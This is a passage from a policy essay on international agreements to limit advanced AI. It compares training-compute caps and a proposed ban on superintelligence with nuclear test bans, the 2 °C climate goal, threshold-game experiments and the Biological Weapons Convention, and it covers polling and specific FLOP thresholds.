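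The test bans could also tolerate late or missed detection. In *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* (1960), the White House adviser Spurgeon Keeny argued that inspectors did not need to catch every violation, because a single secret test would not threaten American security and a series of them would give the inspectors several chances. The United States publicly accused China more than five years after the alleged test, and the military balance had not collapsed in the meantime. By contrast, a state that secretly trains one sufficiently dangerous model can copy it at once, and may never need to break the cap again.

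## The 2 °C climate goal and experiments with uncertain thresholds

The best-known goal in climate policy limits the rise in the world's average temperature since before industrialisation, a result to which every country contributes, whereas a nuclear test ban limits something one government does at one place and time. Governments agreed on 2 °C although nobody knows how much warming is too much. What followed, and the experiments two economists designed to explain it, bear on whether states could cap AI training at a number without knowing where the danger begins.

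### How two degrees became the number

The American economist William Nordhaus suggested the 2 °C figure in the 1970s. As Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) recount in *Three views of two degrees*, he reasoned that warming of 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He gave no data or references, called his way of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 had forgotten proposing it.

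An international advisory group revived the figure in 1990, this time as the point beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change derived the same figure differently. It took the peak average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages, about 16.1 °C, and added half a degree of tolerance, which set the limit at 16.6 °C. The world then averaged about 15.3 °C, which left room for 1.3 degrees of further warming. Adding the 0.7 degrees of warming that had already occurred gave a total of 2 degrees. A tolerance of a quarter of a degree would have given 1.75 degrees, and a tolerance of a whole degree would have given 2.5.

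European Union ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit on warming in 1996. By 2009 the G8 and a forum of major economies that included China and India had endorsed it. That December the Copenhagen Accord recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, although according to Jaeger and Jaeger, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had never discussed the target in its reports. The states at Copenhagen only took note of the accord, but a year later, in Cancún, they put the limit into a formal decision.

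Small island states wanted a 1.5 °C limit. Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target* reports that when Chinese delegates at Copenhagen reportedly tried to remove 1.5 °C from the text, President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The accord kept 2 °C and promised to consider 1.5 °C, and the Cancún decision promised a review. According to Climate Analytics (2015), about 114 governments had backed 1.5 °C over Saudi objections by halfway through the 2015 Paris summit. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

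### A speed limit without drivers

Jaeger and Jaeger consider two common justifications for 2 °C and find that neither singles it out. If the limit marks the edge of a catastrophe, its value depends on which catastrophe is meant. Simulations suggested that the Atlantic's main circulation would survive warming of up to about 2.5 degrees, while evidence on long-term sea level suggested a much lower limit. If the limit balances costs against benefits, its value depends on whose estimates one uses, and the optimal warming in Nordhaus's own later model was about 3.5 degrees.

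Jaeger and Jaeger argue that 2 °C is better understood as a focal point, like the 50 km/h speed limit in many European cities. Nobody can show that 50 is better than 47 or 53. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and 100 would make it too dangerous, but within that range, having a single limit matters more than having the best one. They concede that 3 °C, or 2 degrees Fahrenheit, might have worked as well.

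They also thought that 2 was a much better focal point than 1.5. Five years later, more than a hundred governments backed 1.5. A round number apparently mattered less than a meaning anyone could grasp, the survival of whole countries. Schelling's negotiators fear that one concession will lead to more, but here governments pushed for a stricter limit, and the review promised at Cancún gave them an opportunity to do so. A scheduled review of a training cap could make the cap either stricter or looser.

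Unlike a speed limit, a temperature target does not tell anyone what to do, a weakness in the comparison that Jaeger and Jaeger mention only briefly. The political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel made this a central objection in the journal *Nature* in 2014. *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (Monroe 2014) quotes Kennel as saying that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to". No government can break the 2 °C limit by itself the way a driver can break a speed limit, and if the world passes it, every country will have contributed without violating anything. Victor and Kennel thought that the goal had let politicians pretend to act because it sounded firm, and they proposed replacing it with a set of indicators, some of them closer to what governments control.

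The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, replied that policy needs a single long-term goal and that temperature is the obvious choice because most of the damage depends on it. He wrote that governments might have to renegotiate a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations whenever the science changed, since estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. With a temperature limit, they would keep the goal and adjust only the path to it. He added that reopening the number a year before Paris would delay the talks by years.

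Other critics rejected the objection that the goal couldn't be translated into emissions. Climate Home News' *UN climate change talks* pointed to yearly assessments, since 2010, of the gap between expected emissions and what the limit requires. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), which summarises talks between governments and more than 70 experts under the UN climate convention, explains the method. Warming rises roughly in line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so any temperature limit implies a limit on that total. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, the limit was about 790 billion tonnes of carbon after allowing for other gases. This answers half of the objection, but a world total doesn't determine how much each country may emit, which is what countries fight over.

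Victor answered in The New York Times' *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) that goals change behaviour when they concern things that governments and firms can alter within a few years. He also pointed out that the Cancún text puts the 2 °C limit in a paragraph where the parties "recognize" things, before the passages in which they agree to anything. In his account, supporters of a simple number get it adopted in one friendly forum and then take it to the next, until other countries relent or forget that they objected. Campaigners for an AI limit could do the same, but they might end up with a number that many signatories never meant to honour.

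A cap on training compute largely avoids Kennel's objection, because it applies to each training run and a particular developer either complies or does not. But it is open to Rahmstorf's, because governments would have to keep revisiting the figure as algorithms improved. A ban on superintelligence would not need revising as the science developed, but each government would have to decide for itself what it had promised.

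### The goal in 2026

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5 °C. According to its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), warming on the best remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. Countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to follow that path, but their new national plans, even if fully carried out, would cut them by 11 to 15 percent. Current policies lead to about 2.8 °C by 2100.

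UNEP has kept the 1.5 °C target but now measures progress against a path on which warming exceeds it and later returns to it. Jaeger and Jaeger had expected something similar for 2 °C, and argued that an overshoot no more discredits the target than speeding discredits a speed limit. That is fair, but police enforce speed limits, and the climate target has no equivalent. The goal may have done some good. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026), projections of warming under current policies have fallen since 2015, though progress stalled after 2021. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the goal and how much to cheap solar panels. Governments have kept the goal for 16 years without doing what it requires.

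### Ten players and 150 poker chips

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) offered an explanation for this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* and tested it on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played once for real money, in groups of ten, after five practice rounds. The instructions did not mention the climate.

Each player could give up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given earned each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum, usually €15. Before giving anything, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everybody saw these figures, but they weren't binding.

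In some groups, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised spinning wheel picked the value after they had given their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the size of the loss. A follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), added three narrower ranges, with 100 new students for each. The table combines the two experiments, with ten groups in each row.

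| Threshold, in chips | Loss per player | Average proposal for the group | Average total given | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 98% | 8 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 98% | 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 158 | 154 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 161 | 117 | 55% | 0 |
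| 135 to 165 | €15 | 163 | 113 | 46% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 18% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 25% | 0 |

When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two groups that failed, one player had given far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups less successful. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups failed. Four of them had contributed enough to have a chance of avoiding the loss, at most 20 percent, but the randomly drawn threshold was too high for all four. Players who faced the widest range of possible thresholds proposed the most but gave the least.

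### Why a known edge changes the game

If the threshold is known to be 150 and all ten players give 15 chips, each spends €6, receives €7.50 from the pool and ends with €12.50, up from €11. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, but the group then falls short and that player loses €15 and 5 cents, so nobody gains by defecting. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps the €11 but loses €15, ending at minus €4. One player acting alone cannot reach 150 and has no reason to try. The group therefore has two equilibria, as in the game with lines A and B, but here everybody prefers the one in which all give 15 chips. The players only need to expect it of each other. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement".

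Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and everybody gives all 20 chips, which makes the group safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip again saves €1. Doing so raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average, and the player also loses the 5 cents the chip would have earned. Holding back all ten expensive chips saves €10 at an expected cost of €2. Every player has the same incentive, but the group loses an average of €2 for each €1 chip withheld.

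The general condition follows from this. Let X be the loss, c the cost of an expensive chip, b what a chip earns each player, and R the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. One more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, so giving it pays when X/R + b is at least c, or

R ≤ X / (c − b).

With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the dividing line is a range about 15.8 chips wide. The range from 145 to 155 is 10 chips wide, which is on the safe side of the line, and the range from 140 to 160 is 20 chips wide, which is not. The results changed sharply between those two ranges, as the theory predicted. Players on the wrong side of the line still gave some chips, although pure self-interest implies giving none, mostly because the first ten chips were so cheap.

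### A certain rule about an uncertain danger

With a training cap, governments could be certain about the rule but still uncertain about the danger, as the people who draft such treaties admit. Would certainty about the rule help governments cooperate, as certainty about the threshold helped players in the Magdeburg experiments?

Prominence helped players agree on a number, but whether they kept to it depended on the payoffs. The groups facing a threshold between 140 and 160 chips come close to a test of this. A total of 160 was an excellent focal point because it was certain to be enough and divided evenly into 16 each. Most players chose it, with 69 percent proposing 160 and 64 percent pledging 16, but only a third then gave 16, and no group reached even 140. In the groups facing a threshold between 145 and 155, no equal division in whole chips gave exactly 155, yet the totals came close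 to it.

The experiments therefore do not support the hope that an agreed number will hold by itself. A developer who trains a model 1 percent above the cap has no particular reason to expect that excess to cause disaster, just as the players had little to fear from one missing chip. The deterrent has to come from other states. In the game with the widest range, a fine of more than 80 cents for each missing chip would keep everybody giving 20. If the others caught and recognised only 45 percent of shortfalls, as in the earlier bright-line example, the fine would have to exceed €1.78. An agreed number makes such a fine possible because it defines each party's obligation. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which backed its limits with trade restrictions, but their players had no way to punish each other, so the experiments did not test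 it.

Better science might also help if it narrows the range enough. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised the average contribution by half, but still no group avoided catastrophe. The problem is probably worse for AI, because players in the experiment knew that every value in the range was equally likely, and nobody has comparable odds for training compute. Other laboratory work suggests that cooperation suffers most when people know neither the threshold nor the odds, although groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute a fair share.

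The formula gives some reason for optimism, because a group can tolerate more uncertainty when it has more to lose. If the players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, giving everything would have been an equilibrium even with a range of 100 chips. People who think that advanced AI could kill everyone believe the possible loss is far greater than what they would give up through restraint. If all the governments concerned shared that belief, an uncertain threshold might deter them after all. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large.

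Every player in Magdeburg knew that the loss was real and would fall on all ten alike, but governments do not share that certainty. The Magdeburg players also had identical costs, unlike those in the experiments where a ten-cent difference upset coordination. A government that sees a 50% chance that the catastrophe is real will count only half the loss, so the loss would have to be twice as large to restrain it.

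In the experiments, poker chips add up, as emissions do, so one player can make up for another who contributes little. The danger from AI may instead depend on the single most capable model, in which case restraint by nine states does not offset a tenth that goes ahead. A state that expects a rival to exceed the cap anyway would then gain little safety by complying.

The experiments also offered no reward for crossing the threshold, whereas a government may hope that the first country to build a far more capable system will gain a decisive economic or military lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses 100 if crossing ends in catastrophe and gains 30 if it doesn't. That state will want to cross whenever it puts the chance of catastrophe below about 23 percent. Knowing more precisely where the threshold lies would not restrain it, and would let it work out how far it still had to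 go.

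## Forbidding superintelligence

Since nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, governments could forbid a dangerous capability instead of limiting the amount of training. The broadest such target is superintelligence. The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

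More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The institute's newsletter adds Andrew Yao, a prizewinning computer scientist in Beijing, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of those companies did not sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the time that he had written to the heads of the major AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

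The signers do not all read the sentence the same way. Hardin quotes one signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". A third, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, titled his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

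These differences do little harm in an open letter, but a treaty would have to settle them, and the conditions for lifting the ban may be the hardest to settle. Someone would have to certify the scientific consensus and decide whose public must approve. If each government can decide for itself whether the conditions are met, one that wants to leave can assemble friendly scientists and commission a poll. If all governments must agree, a state that is behind in AI can keep the ban in force indefinitely, which could discourage the leading state from joining.

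### What an inspector would measure

The institute introduces the statement by describing superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". To apply this definition, inspectors would need a list of tasks, the scores of the best people at each one, and a decision on how many failures "essentially all" allows. They could obtain all three, but governments would haggle over each.

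The press release for the same statement uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. Suppose the parties had agreed on a list of 1,000 tasks. A model that beat every human at 600 of them would be a superintelligence by the press release's definition but fall far short of the statement's. A government whose model reached 980 could still argue that the other 20 were the ones that mattered. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used yet another standard when he warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

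*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as any AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The draft accompanies a 2025 book on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. This definition is closer to what people fear, but inspectors can't test for it directly, because a fully conclusive test would require the AI to destroy humanity. They could test parts of the ability, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen, but the parties to the treaty would then argue over whether these add up to the ability to destroy humanity.

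The drafters get round this problem with a legal presumption. If a developer trains a model above set limits on computation without authorisation from a new international agency, the treaty's members must assume that the aim is superintelligence. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that anyone carrying more than a certain amount is a dealer. An inspector would need to show only that the training run exceeded the limits and was not authorised. The definition makes the treaty's purpose clear to the public, but inspectors would mostly be enforcing a compute cap.

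In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, with superintelligence as the extreme case. A chess program is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, while a driverless car is autonomous but not general. This definition gives inspectors three qualities to measure and lets developers stay legal by leaving one of them out.

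Autonomy is the hardest of these to inspect, because developers can add much of it after training by connecting a model to software that lets it use tools and work unattended for days. An inspector who tests a model when training ends may find an assistant that waits for questions, which a customer could turn into an independent agent a week later. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, argues that definitions of prohibited development should be "as crisp as possible" and practical to verify, and that grey areas should fall within the systems that governments permit and manage. His own three-part definition has many grey areas. The same chapter treats computing hardware as a core tool of control, because governments can count and audit it.

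Inspectors might try to apply these definitions before training ends by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save along the way. MIRI's draft would let the agency demand checkpoints and pause a worrying run. But testing a checkpoint shows only what the model can do so far, and later training may add a dangerous ability.

Tests can also be wrong. Suppose that one large training run in 100 would produce a superintelligence, and that a test catches 90 percent of those runs but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 runs, ten would be dangerous. The test would catch nine of them and raise about 50 false alarms. An accused government could truthfully reply that about five in six alarms are false. The tenth dangerous run would go ahead undetected.

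### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description also mentioned enormous possible benefits and extreme risks, and said many researchers thought AI could get from expert level to superhuman level within months or even weeks. The answers therefore show what people think after reading a short briefing from a pollster working for a group that wants a ban.

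A year later, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults online and by telephone. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table compares the main results of both polls. Each figure marked "about" in the first row is the difference between two published figures.

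| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | Never develop it: 30%. Only once it is confirmed safe and controllable: about 34%. Through normal business processes: about 11%. As quickly as possible: 5% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Support: 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Support: 73% |
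| AP-NORC, 2026 | The pace of AI development in the United States | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slow: 8% |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | Extremely or very important: about 80% |

Campaigners can easily overstate these numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) leads with the finding that 64 percent want superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe. That figure combines the first two answers in the table, but the 30 percent who said "never" do not share the statement's view that a ban could one day end. Tegmark went further in the press release, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100.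 His figure counts as opponents everyone who was unsure and the roughly 11 percent who would let companies develop it like any other product.

Respondents could support several policies at once, and many supported policies that conflict. Slow development had 73 percent support and an immediate pause had 64 percent, so at least 37 percent supported both, although a developer cannot do both at once. Regulation "like software" ranked above the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but that group's most supported option was heavily regulated development. Many respondents seem to have been expressing a general attitude rather than choosing a rule.

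AP-NORC's published results contain no question about a ban or a cap. People who think AI is developing too fast may want a treaty, or they may want to keep their jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, which should encourage supporters of an agreement. Majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said that development is too fast.

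Support depends heavily on how strongly a poll question states the danger. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But when YouGov (2026) asked about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, only 22 percent agreed. MIRI's draft treaty opens with roughly that claim.

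None of these results shows whether support would last once people began to lose something because of a cap. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 67 percent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it. A government defending a ban would face voters who hold both opinions. In the midterm elections of November 2026, American voters approved 46 of 47 measures to limit data centres, but they may have been thinking about large buildings near their homes rather than about AI.

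### The case for a vague goal

A ban on superintelligence directly targets what people fear. A minister can explain it in one sentence, without defining a FLOP. Like the 2 °C goal, it does not become outdated when the science changes.

The statement is also easy to sign. Bannon and Rice would probably not have agreed on how many operations to allow in training, or on who should enforce the limit. The institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the race. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The couple in Schelling's department store needed this kind of shared expectation to meet. A government takes less risk in proposing a ban if it thinks its rivals expect one.

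A ban on superintelligence resembles the limits Schelling favoured, such as "no gas" rather than "some gas", but the resemblance is partly superficial. Soldiers on both sides knew what gas was, whereas two governments can each be certain that the other expects a ban on superintelligence and still have different systems in mind.

### The case against

That leaves each side free to deny a breach. Companies are currently open about their aims. Bryson Gillette's respondents, for example, read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI. Under a ban, a company could continue the same project and call it a research assistant. Its government could then dispute the list of tasks, the choice of human experts and the way inspectors ran the tests. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to cheat, even certain detection did not deter it once other states recognised fewer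 than 30 percent of detected breaches. Recognition could easily fall below that level under a ban that depends on a contested definition.

Timing is a worse problem, because the first indisputable evidence of cheating might be a working superintelligence. By then, the state that built it would either have the advantage it wanted or have lost control of the system, and punishment would come too late to undo either. In Fearon's formula, too, an agreement can survive less delay as the rewards of cheating grow.

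Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, MIRI's draft treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" it. But almost any improvement in AI could fit that description, including a faster chip or a better way to clean data. The treaty therefore needs further articles to specify the forbidden activities, and it loses much of the simplicity that made a ban on superintelligence attractive.

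### A treaty that bans by purpose

Governments have already tried banning a technology by its purpose. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention doesn't list forbidden germs or set maximum quantities. Legality depends on purpose, so the same anthrax bacteria are legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme.

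The Biological Weapons Convention was drafted before modern gene editing, but its wording covers engineered pathogens made for war without any amendment. More than 180 states have joined, and no government today claims a right to have biological weapons. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would welcome a similar stigma against building it.

States have not always complied with the convention, which has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

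In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter in 1980, but Western experts disagreed for years about whether meat was the cause. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and scientists who later visited the city showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

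Outsiders had learned of an outbreak of the expected disease beside a suspected weapons plant, but that was not enough to establish a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that a cheating state faces a 50 percent chance that outsiders will notice such evidence and a 20 percent chance that they will then agree on what it means, so its overall chance of punishment is 10 percent. With the payoffs used earlier, a gain of 30 from cheating and a loss of 100 if punished, the expected loss is 10. This is less than the gain, so the state cheats.

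Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The test-ban talks faced the same trade-off between transparency and security. The lack of inspectors also helps a state that makes false accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Russia produced no convincing evidence, and only China voted with it when it asked the Security Council for an investigation, but there was no standing inspectorate with the authority to settle the matter.

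A ban on superintelligence would probably be harder to keep than the ban on biological weapons. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because they added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Governments are unlikely to see superintelligence as adding so little. The Soviet Union also broke the convention for well over a decade without starting a biological war, whereas a single breach of a ban on superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster.

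A laboratory growing dangerous bacteria can be hidden in an ordinary building, but the largest AI training runs need chips and electricity that foreign governments can look for. This would help inspectors of AI only if the treaty covers chips and computation as well as purpose.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

A broad ban on superintelligence depends more on its key word than a numerical cap does, and the American government has given that word another meaning. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order dated 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella reports that he has since called anyone who keeps using the old term "the enemy".

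The new name does not refer to a higher level of ability. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the definition of AI in existing federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people set. Existing laws and contracts keep the old term for now. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ended on 28 November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of the new term.

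On the day of the order, Trump and six technology executives also signed a voluntary safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor check those controls, and a board committee oversees the work.

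Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The government has since become somewhat firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The four layers of control apply however capable a model becomes, and none sets a point at which a company must stop, so the accord on Super Intelligence does not forbid superintelligence.

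The renaming makes the word much less useful in a treaty. Under the order's definition, a ban on Super Intelligence would forbid almost all AI, so no American government would sign it. In the order's title, the president also declares that the era of Super Intelligence has begun, and states will struggle to agree on a stopping place that one of them says it has already passed. Written English still distinguishes the industry's "superintelligence" from the president's "Super Intelligence", but the difference is hard to hear in a speech and would be lost in Chinese, which has no capital letters or spaces between words.

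The new usage may not last. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, its programme for the AI supply chain. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve SI for models at or near the "high bar of super intelligence". Some members of Congress already use "superintelligence" in its older sense. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Sanders called for a ban again in December. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects another attempt in January 2027, when Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him, though members of that majority need not support a ban.

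Negotiators could write their own definition into the treaty, as they usually do, or choose a different term, such as MIRI's "artificial superintelligence". Either would work legally, but a minister who agreed to a ban on superintelligence might still have to explain why it allowed the American government to keep using spam filters.

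## A number for training compute

A cap on training compute avoids any argument over what superintelligence means, but governments would have to choose a number and agree on how to count compute towards it. At least four plans for an international agreement propose a number, and the strictest allows a thousandth as much training compute as the two loosest.

A plan from MIRI by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵ in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, and Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), chose 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the four limits in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and the table follows their figures. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit for measuring clusters.

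| Plan | Training forbidden above | Training needs a licence or monitoring above | Clusters forbidden above | Clusters need a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
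| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

### Existing models as a yardstick

Scher and colleagues set these figures by looking at existing models, because nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Their cap is a little lower than both, so people could keep using existing models of that size but could not train new ones. They chose a low figure because they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

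Legislators also chose thresholds by looking at existing models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That was roughly the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when negotiators settled the text in late 2023. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which was more than any known model had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislature had already used the number in a bill that the governor vetoed. The legislature used it again in SB 53, the AI safety law that California adopted in 2025.

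Other drafters then copied California's threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, New York's RAISE bill also used 10²⁶ FLOP, along with tests based on training cost. (A bill in Michigan did not use compute and covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model.) A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses 10²⁶ FLOP as one of its criteria for which companies to cover, and would let a commission adjust the figure.

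The speed limits in the table follow a different logic, because they determine how long inspectors would have to notice if a state secretly put a legal cluster to illegal use. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at the maximum speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the forbidden total of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre allows clusters ten times as fast, which would reach that total in just under four months. Each plan keeps the same ratio between its two lower lines.

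### Four round numbers

All these caps are powers of ten, as one would expect from Schelling's puzzle about sums of money. Roundness narrows the possible numbers to about four, but governments still have to pick one.

Precedent helps a little more. American legislators have mostly used 10²⁶ FLOP, but none of the four plans uses it as a cap. The case for 10²⁵ is better. It is Al Ramiah and colleagues' cap, the EU's legal threshold, and the point at which Aguirre, and Miotti and colleagues, would both start to require licences. Since June 2026, the AI company Anthropic has also recommended it as the figure for regulating large developers. A diplomat who had to guess the other side's number without asking should probably guess 10²⁵.

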